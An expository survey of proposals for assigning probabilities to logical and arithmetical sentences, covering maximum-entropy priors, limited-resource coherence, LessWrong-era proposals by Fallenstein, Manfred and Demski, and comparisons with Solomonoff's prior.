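If the premises use only one-place predicates, such as "has jaundice", the method usually amounts to maximising entropy. Paris and Vencovská had proved this for a more limited language in 1989. With k predicates, there are 2^k kinds of individual. If there are N individuals, the number of worlds in which the kinds occur in proportions u₁, u₂, … is roughly e^(NH), where H is the entropy of those proportions in natural logarithms. When N is large, a small difference in entropy makes a huge difference to the number of worlds.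 For example, with one predicate P and 1,000 individuals, there are about 5 × 10^35 times as many worlds in which P is true of 500 individuals as worlds in which it is true of 300.

Almost all worlds therefore have proportions close to the highest-entropy proportions that the premises allow. If the premise is that at most about 30% of individuals are P, then about 30% are P in nearly all the remaining worlds, and a named individual is P with probability 0.3. But two proportions can tie for the highest entropy. If the premise is "at most about 30% or at least about 70%", 30% and 70% have the same entropy, and the probability can be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 depending on how one interprets the two uses of "about".

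The connection with entropy fails when the premises contain even one relation. An individual may be related to no others, to one, to two and so on, so there is no longer a finite list of kinds. In nearly all large worlds, no two individuals satisfy exactly the same descriptions, so counting the individuals of each kind doesn't simplify anything. Grove and colleagues suspect that this sort of entropy has no role here.

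The limit may not exist either. Suppose the premises say that R pairs individuals off, with at most one left over. "Everyone has a partner" is then true in all the worlds when N is even and in none when N is odd, so the fraction alternates between 1 and 0. Fagin had already shown that such limits can fail to exist once the language has a relation. Grove and colleagues report from their companion papers that no program can determine in general whether the limit exists, even for premises without statistics or equality and with only two levels of nested quantifiers. Sentences about relations can describe the complete run of a program, so a question about finite worlds can depend on whether the program ever stops.

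Arithmetic has a more basic problem, because its axioms are true only in infinite worlds. No world satisfies them for any N, so there is no fraction to calculate. One could instead count finite worlds that resemble arithmetic as closely as possible, each with a largest number and without the sums and products that would exceed it. But there is only one such world for each N, apart from the labels, so counting produces no uncertainty. The fraction for "this equation has a solution" is 0 until N is large enough to include a solution and the numbers needed to check it, and 1 from then on. Its limit is the truth value of the sentence. The fraction for "the largest number is even" has no limit, because it alternates between 0 and 1 as N grows.

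### Entropy on growing sublanguages

A later approach assumes the Gaifman condition and an infinite world in which every individual has a name a₁, a₂, a₃, …. Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2022) work out many of its consequences in *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic*. If the language has one two-place relation R, there are n² basic facts about the first n individuals and 2^(n²) complete descriptions of them. The n-entropy of a prior is the entropy of the probabilities it gives to these descriptions. One prior has greater entropy than another if its n-entropy is higher for every large enough n. A prior is maximal if it satisfies the premises and no other prior that satisfies them has greater entropy.

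This definition works for relations because it measures entropy over complete descriptions instead of over the proportions of different kinds of individual. Without premises, the only maximal prior is the one in which a fair coin toss decides each basic fact. Its n-entropy is n² bits, the highest possible for every n. So this approach starts from the coin-tossing prior of the 1960s, which gives every general claim probability 0 or 1.

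Maximising entropy has this effect because the particular facts can contribute up to n² bits, while being undecided about a general claim adds at most one. If R is certain to be symmetric, one coin toss settles each pair of individuals and one settles whether each individual bears R to itself, so the n-entropy is at most n(n + 1)/2 bits. For 100 individuals, this is 5,050 bits, compared with 10,000 for the coin-tossing prior. If a reasoner gives weight 0.01 to the prior that makes R symmetric and the rest to the coin-tossing prior, the weighted average of their entropies is 49.5 bits below the maximum, and the mixture's entropy can exceed that average by at most one bit. For any fixed positive probability of symmetry, the loss of entropy grows with n.

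The main theorem of Landes and colleagues covers premises that have positive probability under the coin-tossing prior. For such premises there is exactly one maximal prior, and the reasoner gets it by conditioning the coin-tossing prior on them. For example, "a₁ stands in R to a₂, or a₂ stands in R to a₁" has probability 3/4 under the coin-tossing prior, and conditioning on it raises the probability of each half from 1/2 to 2/3.

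The theorem has odd results when the premises contain quantifiers. For example, the second half of the premise "a₁ has F, or something stands in R to everything" has probability 0 under the coin-tossing prior, so updating on the premise makes the reasoner certain that a₁ has F. The premise does not favour either half, and she infers the first only because she was already certain that the second was false.

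In general, once one fixes the basic facts about the individuals named in a premise, everything else in the premise has probability 0 or 1. The reasoner can therefore replace the premise with one that has no quantifiers. Williamson considers this a great advantage because it makes a large class of inferences decidable. A program can find the replacement premises and then calculate with a truth table. However, every general claim that mentions no individuals starts with probability 0 or 1, and no premise with positive probability can change that value. Most open questions in mathematics are such claims.

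### Premises of probability zero

The theorem does not cover the axioms of arithmetic. Some of them have probability 0 under the coin-tossing prior, so the reasoner cannot update on them. But maximising entropy does not always require updating, and it sometimes gives a sensible answer where updating fails. If the premise is that R is symmetric, the maximal prior corresponds to one coin toss for each pair of distinct individuals and one for each individual with itself. Landes and colleagues also consider the premise that "everything is F" has probability 0.7. The maximal prior then gives probability 0.7 to the world where everything is F and distributes the remaining 0.3 as coin tosses would, so a₁ is F with probability 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85.

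Answers of this kind can still be wrong for arithmetic. Suppose the premises say that "less than" puts all the individuals in a single order, without ties or loops, which requires adding equality to the language of Landes and colleagues. The first n individuals have n! possible orders, and the maximal prior makes them all equally likely for every n. With probability 1, the resulting order has no smallest member and, like the fractions, has another individual between any two. A reasoner who knows only that numbers come in an order would therefore be certain, wrongly, that there is no smallest number.

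She could add the missing fact as another premise, but then there may be no maximal prior. Suppose she adds "some number is not the successor of any number", which is true in arithmetic because of zero. In a table where the entry in row i and column j records whether aᵢ is the successor of aⱼ, the premise means that some row contains only "no". Landes and colleagues' argument for sentences of this form works as follows.

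1. Take any prior P that is certain of the premise.
2. Make a new prior P′ by moving every row of the table down by one and filling the new first row with coin tosses. P′ is still certain that some row consists entirely of "no".
3. Compare the entropies for the first n individuals. P′ has lost row n of the old table, which contributed at most n bits, and has gained a row that contributes exactly n bits. Its n-entropy is therefore at least as high as that of P.
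4. P and P′ are different, because the first row with any chance of being all "no" is one place lower in P′. Mixing two different priors equally gives an entropy higher than the average of theirs. The mixture therefore has greater entropy than P.

P could be any prior that satisfies the premise, so none of them has maximal entropy. Landes and colleagues prove the same for premises with any larger number of alternations between "some" and "every".

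They suggest two repairs. Moving the rows down only postpones the special individual and does not make the prior any more even in an intuitive sense, so they first propose counting one prior as having greater entropy than another only if it does under every reordering of the names that the premises don't mention. But a reasoner can still raise the entropy by spreading the probability more thinly over the candidates. For example, suppose each individual independently has the same small probability s of being the successor of nothing. The probability that at least one of the first k individuals is like this is 1 − (1 − s)^k, which tends to 1 as k grows, as the premise requires. A smaller s always gives greater entropy, but s = 0 violates the premise, so there is no best choice. The second repair is to accept any prior whose entropy is high enough for practical purposes.

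This is a reasonable compromise for the premise by itself but not for arithmetic. For any positive s, the reasoner is certain that infinitely many individuals are not successors of anything, whereas arithmetic has only one such individual. If she adds the premise that there is only one, she can no longer treat the individuals alike, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1.

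Williamson adopts a more cautious convention. If no prior is maximal, the reasoner draws only the conclusions on which all the priors satisfying the premises agree. This avoids an arbitrary choice but gives up on choosing among coherent priors, which was the reason for maximising entropy.

### The entropy-limit conjecture

Owen Barnett and Jeff Paris proposed another method in 2008. They restrict the premises to the first n individuals, find the distribution with the highest entropy, and let n grow. Their method is easier to calculate, but it can also fail. For the premise "some number is not the successor of any number", the number that is not a successor is equally likely to be any of the first n, so the chance that it is among the first hundred tends to 0. The limit is the coin-tossing prior, which gives the premise probability 0. For some other premises, the limit does not exist.

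In 2017, Williamson proposed the entropy-limit conjecture, which states that the two methods agree whenever the limit exists and satisfies the premises. Earlier work had confirmed it for premises with only one-place predicates and for those that need only "there exists" at the front, and *Towards the entropy-limit conjecture* (2021) added premises that need only "for all", along with various premises about probabilities. Williamson still listed the general conjecture as a central open question in 2023. The confirmed cases do not include the axioms of arithmetic. For example, "Every number has a successor" combines "for all" with "there exists" if the language expresses "successor" as a relation.

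A proof would support the idea that each set of axioms has a normal or default model, the least informative world in which the axioms hold. For the axioms of order, this would be the fractions in their usual order, and for a single symmetric relation it would be a version of the Rado graph. In both cases, the maximal prior produces this structure, apart from the labels, with probability 1. A default model makes every general claim either true or false, so a reasoner who relies on it has no doubts about such claims.

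PA is even harder to handle because it has infinitely many axioms, while the theorems of Landes and colleagues cover finitely many premises in a language without function symbols or equality. They suggest adding functions and equality as a natural next step, but extending the language would not be enough. If the names a₁, a₂, … are the numerals, the axioms and the Gaifman condition already fix the probability of every arithmetical sentence at 0 or 1, so maximizing entropy cannot change it. If the names can refer to any numbers, most of the entropy comes from uncertainty about which name refers to which number. An undecided sentence such as "PA is consistent" can add at most one bit to this, so its probability could depend almost entirely on whether its truth or its falsehood leaves more uncertainty about the names.

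## Reasoners with limited time, 1967 to 2012

Most open questions in mathematics are not known to be independent of any axioms. Someone wondering whether a large number is prime knows that a proof or a refutation exists, and lacks only the time to find it. Coherent probabilities cannot express this kind of uncertainty, because coherence requires every theorem to have probability 1 from the start. Several authors therefore loosened the coherence rules to cover only what the reasoner has had time to work out.

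The statistician Leonard Savage described the problem in 1967. If a person has to bet on a remote digit of pi, the theory of personal probability requires her to compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize.

### Implications that bind only once recognised

Hacking, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, online edition 2012), quotes Savage's remark and proposes a weaker theory. The usual theory treats a possibility as open unless logic rules it out, while Hacking's treats it as open to a person until she knows that it fails. She has to give a necessary truth probability 1 only if she knows it, and has to satisfy P(A) ≤ P(B) only once she has recognised that A implies B. Hacking points out that someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B, because she has never put the two together.

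The betting argument still holds in a weaker form. A loss counts against a reasoner only if she would suffer it in every case she has not yet ruled out. If she gives each possible value of a digit of pi a probability of 1/10, no set of bets at those odds makes her lose in every such case, because as far as she knows any of the ten values could be right. But if she gives each value 1/2 while recognising that only one can be right, she will pay $5 for ten tickets, one on each value, that she can see will return only $1 in total.

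Unlike full coherence, Hacking's theory lets a reasoner learn from a proof. Suppose she gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3, and treats them as independent. "A and not B" then has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. When she finds a proof that A implies B, she rules out that case and divides the probabilities of the remaining cases by their total, 0.58. P(A) falls to 0.18/0.58, or about 0.31, and P(B) rises to 0.30/0.58, or about 0.52.

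The theory is weak because it places few constraints on reasoners who notice few logical relations. A reasoner who never recognises that A and "not A" are incompatible may give both a probability of 0.9. The theory also provides no method for choosing the values 0.6 and 0.3.

In a 2012 paper, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane compared several strategies for handling uncertainty about the digits of pi. One can relax what counts as possible, require probabilities for fewer sentences, or accept that the reasoner is incoherent and measure how badly. Their measure is the loss that a bookmaker could force on the reasoner, relative to the amount at stake. It can be used to compare incoherent reasoners, but it does not provide a prior.

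### Coherence on a finite pool

Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) made the idea of limited deduction more exact. The reasoner considers a finite pool of sentences, and a proof counts only if every sentence in it belongs to the pool. Her probabilities must be coherent relative to those proofs alone. If the only short proof of C uses a lemma B that is outside the pool, then C can have any probability. Once she adds B and the other steps of the proof, C must have probability 1. The pool, rather than anyone's psychology, now determines which implications count as recognised. A program can check whether the probabilities are coherent, because there are only finitely many sentences and proofs.

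Gaifman cites the randomised primality tests that Michael Rabin, and Robert Solovay with Volker Strassen, developed in the 1970s. These tests give evidence for an arithmetical statement without proving it. In the Solovay-Strassen test, one picks a random number below n and does a quick calculation with it. If n is prime, it always passes. If n is odd and not prime, at least half of the possible picks make it fail, so it passes 20 independent tests with probability at most 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million.

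The reasoner needs a prior to turn this into a probability that n is prime. About one in 115 odd numbers near 10^100 is prime, so she can start with odds of 1 to 114. Twenty passes multiply those odds by at least 2^20, to more than 9,000 to 1 in favour. A fully coherent reasoner would have no use for the tests, but the calculation makes sense for a reasoner whose limited pool of sentences includes "n is prime" and the test results but no full proof or refutation.

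The figure of one in 115 comes from treating n as a typical odd number of its size. If n also has the form 2^p − 1, she could instead treat it as a typical number of that form, which would give different starting odds. Coherence on a pool permits both choices and many others, so she still needs a rule for choosing one. The obvious candidates were again a uniform prior and maximum entropy.

### Counting the assignments not yet refuted

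In 2012, Benja Fallenstein, a member of LessWrong, took up Gaifman's idea to build a prior for a program that has to choose between actions before it can prove what each would lead to. A possible world is any way of labelling all sentences of PA below a certain length true or false, even if the labelling contains a hidden contradiction. The program lists the theorems of PA up to some limit, throws out every world that one of them refutes, and gives the remaining worlds equal probability. Fallenstein's limits were absurdly large (the maximum length was 3^^^3 symbols, a tower of 3s more than seven trillion levels high), but they were finite, so a program could in principle finish the calculation.

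Fallenstein chose the uniform prior "for lack of a better idea" and was more confident in the definition of a possible world than in the weights. Labelling every sentence by a coin toss gives the completions of PA a total probability of 0. Using a finite pool of sentences and finitely many theorems about them avoids this problem, because some worlds always keep positive probability.

The probability of A depends on which sentences are in the pool. If the pool contains only A and a sentence X that implies A, three worlds remain once the reasoner has proved the implication, and A is true in two of them, so P(A) = 2/3. Adding a sentence known to imply "not A" brings P(A) back to 1/2. Notation affects which sentences fall below the length limit, and one member of the forum asked whether this effect would ever disappear. Fallenstein could only guess that two notations might differ by a bounded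 amount once the limits are large enough.

*Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, a post by another member, Manfred, turned this into a procedure for a reasoner with limited time. In its example, a robot has ten seconds to name the last digit of the trillionth prime, and wins a cookie if it is right. The robot proves what it can in that time, then takes the maximum entropy distribution consistent with what it has proved, treating each sentence as an atom with no internal structure.

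At the start, the robot has proved nothing, so each of the ten sentences from "the last digit is 0" to "the last digit is 9" gets probability 1/2. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to label the sentences true or false. When the robot proves that at least one is true, 1,023 labelings are left, and each sentence gets 512/1023. When it also proves that no two are true together, ten labelings are left, and each digit gets 1/10. If it then rules out the even digits and 5, then 1, 3, 7 and 9 get 1/4 each. The right answer is 3, so with more time the probability of 3 would reach 1.

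The same steps are easier to follow with three sentences, A, B and C, of which exactly one is true.

| Latest theorem | Assignments left | Assignments with A true | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 4/8 |
| At least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The last theorem in the table does not mention A, but it raises the probability of A from 1/4 to 1/3 by removing an assignment in which A is false. The robot therefore has to keep track of everything it has linked to A, directly or through other sentences. A correct theorem can also move a probability the wrong way. If A is true, the second and third theorems lower its probability from 4/7 to 1/4.

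The order of the proofs affects the robot's probabilities only if time runs out before the robot has found all four theorems. Suppose the second theorem it proves is that B and C are not both true. Five assignments are left, as before, but A is now true in three of them, so P(A) is 3/5 instead of 2/5. The difference comes only from which theorem the robot happened to prove second, not from anything about A.

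Treating sentences as atoms avoids the contradictions that arise from giving every undecided sentence probability 1/2. One member of the forum asked what happens if A, B, "A and B" and "A and not B" all start at 1/2, since different ways of repairing the numbers give different results. Manfred replied that until the robot proves something connecting them, "A and B" is just another label. The robot may give "A and B" a higher probability than A without contradicting anything it has proved. Once it has proved what the two labels mean, four truth assignments are left, so A and B get 1/2 each and the two conjunctions get 1/4 each, whichever connection it proved first.

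### Generalisations and their instances

Wei Dai, another member, asked how the robot would handle a sentence with a quantifier. Let G be "for all x, Q(x)", where Q is a property one can check by calculation. G is an atom, so it starts at probability 1/2, as does each instance Q(0), Q(1) and so on.

Suppose the robot proves that G implies Q(0). It discards the assignment in which G is true and Q(0) is false, which leaves three, and G is true in only one of them. P(G) has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. After it has proved that G implies each of n instances, G can be true in only one way, with all n instances true. If G is false, the instances can have any combination of truth values, and there are 2^n of these. So

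P(G) = 1/(1 + 2^n).

For n = 10, this is 1/1025. Yet the robot has learned only that "every number has Q" implies "0 has Q", "1 has Q" and so on, which anyone who understands the sentence already knows.

Next, the robot starts proving the instances. When it has proved k of the n, the remaining instances can be labelled in 2^(n−k) ways if G is false, so P(G) = 1/(1 + 2^(n−k)). Each proof roughly doubles P(G) while it is small, but proving all ten only returns it to 1/2, its value before the robot considered any instances. Checking instances can never raise P(G) above 1/2, even if a reasoner checks a billion without finding an exception.

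Q(0) is certain if G is true and has probability 1/2 if G is false, so proving Q(0) doubles the odds of G, as a confirmed prediction should. But the robot must first recognise that G implies Q(0), and recognising this halves the odds, so the two steps together leave the odds of G unchanged.

In practice they do not even cancel. To show that G implies Q(1,000), the robot only has to substitute a number into a formula, whereas proving Q(1,000) may take a long calculation. The robot will therefore usually prove theorems of the first kind faster. If it has recognised 1,000 consequences of G and confirmed 900 of them, P(G) is 1/(1 + 2^100), or less than 1 in 10^30. With more time, the number of unconfirmed consequences can keep growing, and P(G) can then tend to 0 even if every instance is provable.

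Here, too, P(G) depends on the order in which the robot proves theorems. A robot that proves ten instances of G before noticing that they follow from G keeps P(G) at 1/2 throughout, because each implication it proves afterwards rules out nothing new. A robot that first proves the ten implications from G to its instances assigns G a probability of 1/1025, although neither robot has found any reason to doubt G.

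Inflating a probability is just as easy. Suppose the robot has proved only that each of ten conjunctions, "A and B₁" up to "A and B₁₀", implies A. If A is false, all ten are false, but if A is true, they can have any of 1,024 combinations of truth values, so A gets probability 1024/1025. Once the robot has also proved that "A and B₁" implies B₁, that A and B₁ together imply "A and B₁", and likewise for the other nine, A's probability drops back to 1/2. A sentence's probability therefore rises when the robot proves that many others imply it, and falls when the robot proves that it implies many others, until the robot finds the theorems that cancel these effects.

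Manfred accepted the calculation and conceded that one would expect "3 is prime, 5 is prime, 7 is prime" at least to make the robot guess that all odd numbers are prime. But he argued that the robot was doing what it was designed to do. There is only one way for every instance to be true and many ways for some instance to be false, so the maximum entropy value for a generalisation is close to 0. He suggested the trouble is that people expect simple patterns rather than maximum entropy, and that they are often right.

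That diagnosis seems correct. Carnap's equal weights on possible worlds had the same problem, since observing some individuals taught a reasoner nothing about the others. Manfred's robot has a further fault, because it starts with a probability of 1/2 for G only because it hasn't looked at what G means.

Simple patterns can mislead too, and one participant gave an example from geometry. A smooth structure is, roughly, a way of doing calculus on a space. Ordinary n-dimensional space has essentially one smooth structure for every n except 4, and uncountably many for n = 4. A reasoner who had settled every other case and expected the pattern to hold for n = 4 would be badly wrong. The same participant thought the example of the trillionth prime had made the method look better than it is. It is a theorem that the last digits of primes are spread evenly over 1, 3, 7 and 9 in the long run, so a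 robot that gives each digit probability 1/4 will be right about a quarter of the time. Nothing guarantees this for other functions, such as the last digit of the number of groups with n elements. The objection is fair, although a probability of 1/4 can be reasonable for a single question even when no long-run frequency supports it.

Members of the forum also discussed giving the robot a little more information. If it is told that 3, 5, 7 and 11 have a certain property, maximum entropy over all ways of labelling the numbers still gives a probability of 1/2 that 9 has it. If the robot also learns that a definition of the property fits in 14 characters, and spreads its probability over short definitions instead of labellings, simple rules such as "all odd numbers" count for more. It is then more likely than not that 9 has the property, although the property might still be "is prime", which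 would exclude 9. This approach brings back the problem of choosing a language, because the length of a definition depends on the notation.

### No contradictions up to a fixed depth

One can remove the dependence on the order of proofs by fixing in advance how far to search. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, a later LessWrong post that credits Fallenstein with the idea, uses a single number D, called the depth of analysis. Let P₀ be the prior that labels every sentence true or false by a fair coin toss. Then

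P_D(A) = P₀(A, given that the labels contain no contradiction of length D or less).

In other words, one tosses a coin for every sentence, checks the result for short contradictions, and tosses all the coins again if any turn up. This process ends with probability 1, because only finitely many sentences are short enough to appear in a contradiction of length D. Any sentence longer than D has probability exactly 1/2. If A is a theorem, P_D(A) = 1 once D is large enough to cover a proof, and if A is refutable, P_D(A) = 0 once D is large enough.

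For each D, the answer depends on how long sentences are in the chosen notation, but no longer on which theorems a program found first. The calculation is infeasible in practice because the number of sentences of length D or less grows exponentially with D, and the number of ways to label them grows exponentially with the number of sentences. The problem with generalisations is also likely to return. "G is true and Q(1,000) is false" can be a short contradiction even when Q(1,000) has only a very long proof, so at many depths G will have unconfirmed consequences that count against it.

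For an independent sentence A, it is unclear whether P_D(A) approaches any value as D grows. In Fallenstein's version, the probabilities eventually stop changing if the pool of sentences stays fixed while the list of theorems grows, because every contradictory world drops out. The difficulty comes from letting the pool grow as well.

One participant in the discussion of the later post argued that P(A) could not converge to any value strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that P(A) is 1/2 at some stage, and that the next contradiction to be excluded consists of Z, "Z implies A" and "not A", where the first two sentences are new. A quarter of the assignments that make A false also make both new sentences true, so they are excluded. No assignment that makes A true is affected, so P(A) jumps from 1/2 to 4/7. Infinitely many sentences could serve as Z, so jumps of this size would keep occurring.

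The argument is suggestive, but it covers one contradiction at a time, while increasing D excludes many at once. Suppose A is a new symbol that appears in no axiom. Then Z, "Z implies not A" and A form a contradiction of about the same length, and excluding it moves P(A) back from 4/7 to 1/2. For this reason, the post's author expected the probability of such a sentence to converge to 1/2. Nobody in the discussion proved this or settled the question for independent sentences in general.

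Another participant proposed to guarantee convergence by tossing a coin for each sentence in a fixed order and, whenever a contradiction is found, reversing the truth value of the latest sentence involved. But this is close to the earlier method of tossing coins only where the axioms leave a choice, and the probabilities again depend on the order of the sentences.

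## Random theories as a prior, 2012

Manfred's robot spreads probability evenly over labellings, so it treats arithmetic as patternless. Two proposals from 2012 favoured simple claims instead. Demski builds a theory by drawing sentences at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones. Hutter and colleagues list sentences, choose a possible world for each, and give more weight to the worlds chosen for sentences near the start of the list.

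### Building a theory one sentence at a time

Demski's process has three steps.

1. A random grammar produces a sentence by choosing each part of it ("and", "for all", a predicate and so on) with a fixed probability.
2. If the sentence contradicts the axioms or the sentences kept so far, the process discards it. Otherwise the process keeps it.
3. The process returns to step 1 and never stops.

The prior of A is the probability that the process ever keeps A.

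The language has an infinite stock of numbered symbols. Demski suggests writing each number digit by digit, with a probability of 1/11 for each digit and 1/11 for stopping. The number 7 then has probability 1/121, and the number 1234 has probability 1/161,051. Long sentences are rarer because they need more choices, but every sentence has a positive probability. Demski starts without axioms, so his prior is coherent relative to logic alone. For a prior over PA, one starts with the axioms of PA in the theory.

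With probability 1, the process settles every sentence A after finitely many draws, so the result is a completion. If the kept sentences never refute A, the grammar eventually produces A and the process keeps it. If they do refute A, the process eventually keeps "not A" instead. In effect, Demski applies the Lindenbaum construction to a list of sentences in random order.

His proof of coherence takes the four rules in turn.

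- If A is refutable, the process always discards it, so P(A) = 0.
- If A is provable, it never contradicts the kept sentences, and the grammar produces it sooner or later with probability 1. So P(A) = 1.
- Suppose that A implies B and the process has kept A. Anything that refuted B would also refute A, so the process can never rule out B and eventually keeps it. So P(A) ≤ P(B).
- The process keeps "A and B" exactly when it keeps both sentences, and "A or B" exactly when it keeps at least one. The addition rule follows.

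The prior also has a floor. If A is consistent with the axioms, the process keeps it whenever it comes up first, so P(A) is at least the probability of drawing A. The same goes for "not A", so no independent sentence starts at 0 or 1. Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes a version in which a sentence of length ℓ has a draw weight of 2^−ℓ. A consistent sentence that takes 20 binary digits to write then has a prior of at least about one in a million. Its prior may be much higher, because drawing any consistent sentence that implies A also settles A. (Hahn reports a different fault, in how the prior handles statistical evidence, which prompted further proposals from 2013 on.)

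### Approximating the prior

No program can carry out step 2 exactly because, as *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes, that would take a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. Demski's approximation limits the time spent searching for contradictions. To estimate P(A), a program starts with an empty list and a time limit t. It draws a sentence, adds it to the list, spends time t looking for a contradiction, and removes the sentence if it finds one. It repeats these steps until the list contains A or "not A", which ends the run. The program records which it was, increases t and starts a new run with an empty list. Its estimate is the proportion of runs that ended with A.

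The estimate converges to P(A) because every contradiction can be found in finite time. As t grows, the chance that a run contains an undetected contradiction tends to 0, and the faulty early runs have less effect on the estimate. If the first 1,000 runs are all wrong, they can shift the estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points after a million runs.

However, as with other limit computable priors over arithmetic, no algorithm can calculate how long to wait, because no computable function of the list's length bounds the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction in it.

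Convergence also places no limits on the intermediate estimates. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, point out that a program could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it found a proof and still converge to a coherent prior. Demski, however, thinks that in his own approximation the probability of a general claim with a very long proof will tend to rise as the program finds more true instances, but he says that making this precise would require further assumptions.

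### Why not use Solomonoff's prior?

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s. Imagine a universal computer, which can run any program, running one generated by random coin tosses. The prior probability of a string is the probability that the computer's output begins with that string. A program of ℓ binary digits contributes 2^−ℓ, so strings with short programs get high probability. The prior is attractive because it is nearly as good as any computable prior, in the sense that for each computable prior there is a positive constant c such that Solomonoff's prior gives every string at least c times the probability the computable prior gives it.

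Demski gives two reasons against applying Solomonoff's prior to a sequence whose nth digit is 1 if sentence n is true and 0 if it is false. First, the prior ignores what the digits stand for, so a reasoner who has accepted A still gives some probability to "not A", which has another place in the sequence. Second, Solomonoff's programs print their digits in order, but a program that searches for proofs finds theorems out of order, and in general no program can sort them.

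Conditioning on the digits being logically consistent cannot fix this, because a universal computer fed with coin tosses is a program that uses coin tosses, and by Jockusch and Soare's theorem such a program has probability 0 of producing a completion of PA.

Demski considers letting programs print their digits in any order, each with its position. A program could then contradict itself by printing both 0 and 1 for the same position, in which case one could accept the earlier digit, throw out the program, or accept the latest digit. Each option covers at least as many hypotheses as the one before, but no program can approximate the prior that results from accepting the latest digit. None of the options makes the digits obey logic, so Demski's process checks each new sentence for consistency.

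The LessWrong member cousin_it (2018) later proposed the direct approach anyway, in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*. The proposal was to search for proofs in PA and update Solomonoff's prior on each digit that the search settled, in the hope that the prior would pick up any computable pattern among the theorems long before the search reached their proofs. Vanessa Kosoy, another member, replied that known results cover the prediction of regular subsequences but not relationships between digits in general.

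cousin_it withdrew the claim and gave a simple example of how such learning can fail. Suppose a prior gives probability 1/2 to "the even-numbered digits are all 0 and the others are random" and 1/2 to "the odd-numbered digits are all 0 and the others are random". If every digit turns out to be 0, each new digit favours one hypothesis and then the other. The probability that all even-numbered digits are 0 moves back and forth between 1/3 and 1/2 for ever, although no digit ever contradicts it. It isn't known from this example whether Solomonoff's prior behaves as badly.

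Wei Dai's objection is more damaging. A short program could search all proofs up to length 10^100, print the right digit for every sentence it settles, and toss a coin for the rest. This program would fit everything the reasoner had proved, and few programs of similar length would fit as well. Because the reasoner favours short programs, it would end up trusting programs of this type and again giving nearly every other sentence a probability of 1/2.

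### How much the grammar matters

Demski also has to choose how often to draw each sentence. Suppose the axioms imply that exactly two of the sentences A, B and C are true, and say nothing else about them. To keep the example small, let the grammar produce only these three. The process keeps the first sentence it draws and the first different one after that, and the axioms then rule out the third. So A is false only if it is the last to appear. If the draw probabilities are a, b and c, this happens with probability

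b × c/(a + c) + c × b/(a + b).

The two terms correspond to the orders B, C, A and C, B, A.

| Draw probabilities of A, B and C | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 5/6 | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The axioms are the same in every row. Under Hahn's weights, an abbreviation that makes A one binary digit shorter than B and C is enough to move the reasoner from the first row to the second. In general, an independent sentence has a prior of at least 0.99 if the grammar produces it with probability 0.99, and at most 0.01 if the grammar produces its negation with that probability.

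Solomonoff's prior similarly depends on the choice of universal computer, but only up to a constant factor. Any universal computer can run another's programs if they start with a suitable preamble. If the preamble is k bits long, the first computer's prior for any string is at least 2^−k times the second's.

No such bound follows for Demski's prior, because small differences between grammars can build up over many draws. Suppose that A₁, A₂, A₃, … are logically unrelated and that a grammar produces only these sentences and their negations. If it is equally likely to produce each sentence and its negation, the first n sentences are all true with probability (1/2)^n. If it is twice as likely to produce each sentence as its negation, the probability is (2/3)^n. The two grammars' probabilities for any single draw differ by at most a factor of 2, but for n = 100 the probabilities that the first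 n sentences are all true differ by a factor of about 3 trillion.

A full grammar also produces long conjunctions and general claims, which might reduce the gap. Demski compares his prior, as applied to sequences, with the prior that throws out self-contradictory programs. He conjectures only that the two are exponentially equivalent, which means that each satisfies

P₁(x) > α P₂(x)^β

relative to the other, for some positive constants α and β. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, a string with probability 1/1,000 under one prior could have a probability barely above one in a million under the other. A constant factor adds a fixed amount to the evidence needed for a conclusion, whereas an exponent can multiply it. Demski doubts that a constant factor is enough, because describing a program in first-order logic may take too many symbols. If his conjecture holds for every reasonable grammar,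 any two grammars give exponentially equivalent priors for sequences.

Neither kind of bound tightly constrains the probability of a single undecided sentence. If two priors agree up to a factor of 1,000, one can assign a sentence a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.0009.

Garrabrant and colleagues draw random programs instead of sentences from a grammar, and accept a program's whole output if it is consistent with what they have already accepted. One draw can then add infinitely many sentences, such as all the axioms of PA, even though no single consistent sentence in the language of arithmetic implies all of those axioms.

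*Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better Than the Original* explains why drawing the sentence "everything program T prints is true" doesn't have the same effect as drawing T itself. Suppose that T prints only theorems. Demski's process might first draw "T prints something false", which can be consistent because in some models the false sentence appears at a step that no numeral names. The process must then discard the sentence that endorses T, whereas the version that draws programs eventually accepts T with probability 1, because nothing it has accepted can contradict the theorems themselves. The two versions reach the same final probabilities for the theorems here, but their approximations can differ greatly, which matters for a reasoner that hopes to trust theorems before finding their proofs.

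The approximation to the program version is no more practical. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, the number of steps in the search for contradictions at stage t is an exponential tower of t 2s. At stage 5, that number has nearly 20,000 digits.

### Convergence or approximation

When critics complain that Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of computer, the standard reply from its defenders is that reasoners who chose different computers will almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. This follows from a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which requires that the priors give probability 0 to the same events, as the constant-factor bound guarantees. Critics also complain that no program can compute the prior, and the usual reply is that programs can approximate it.

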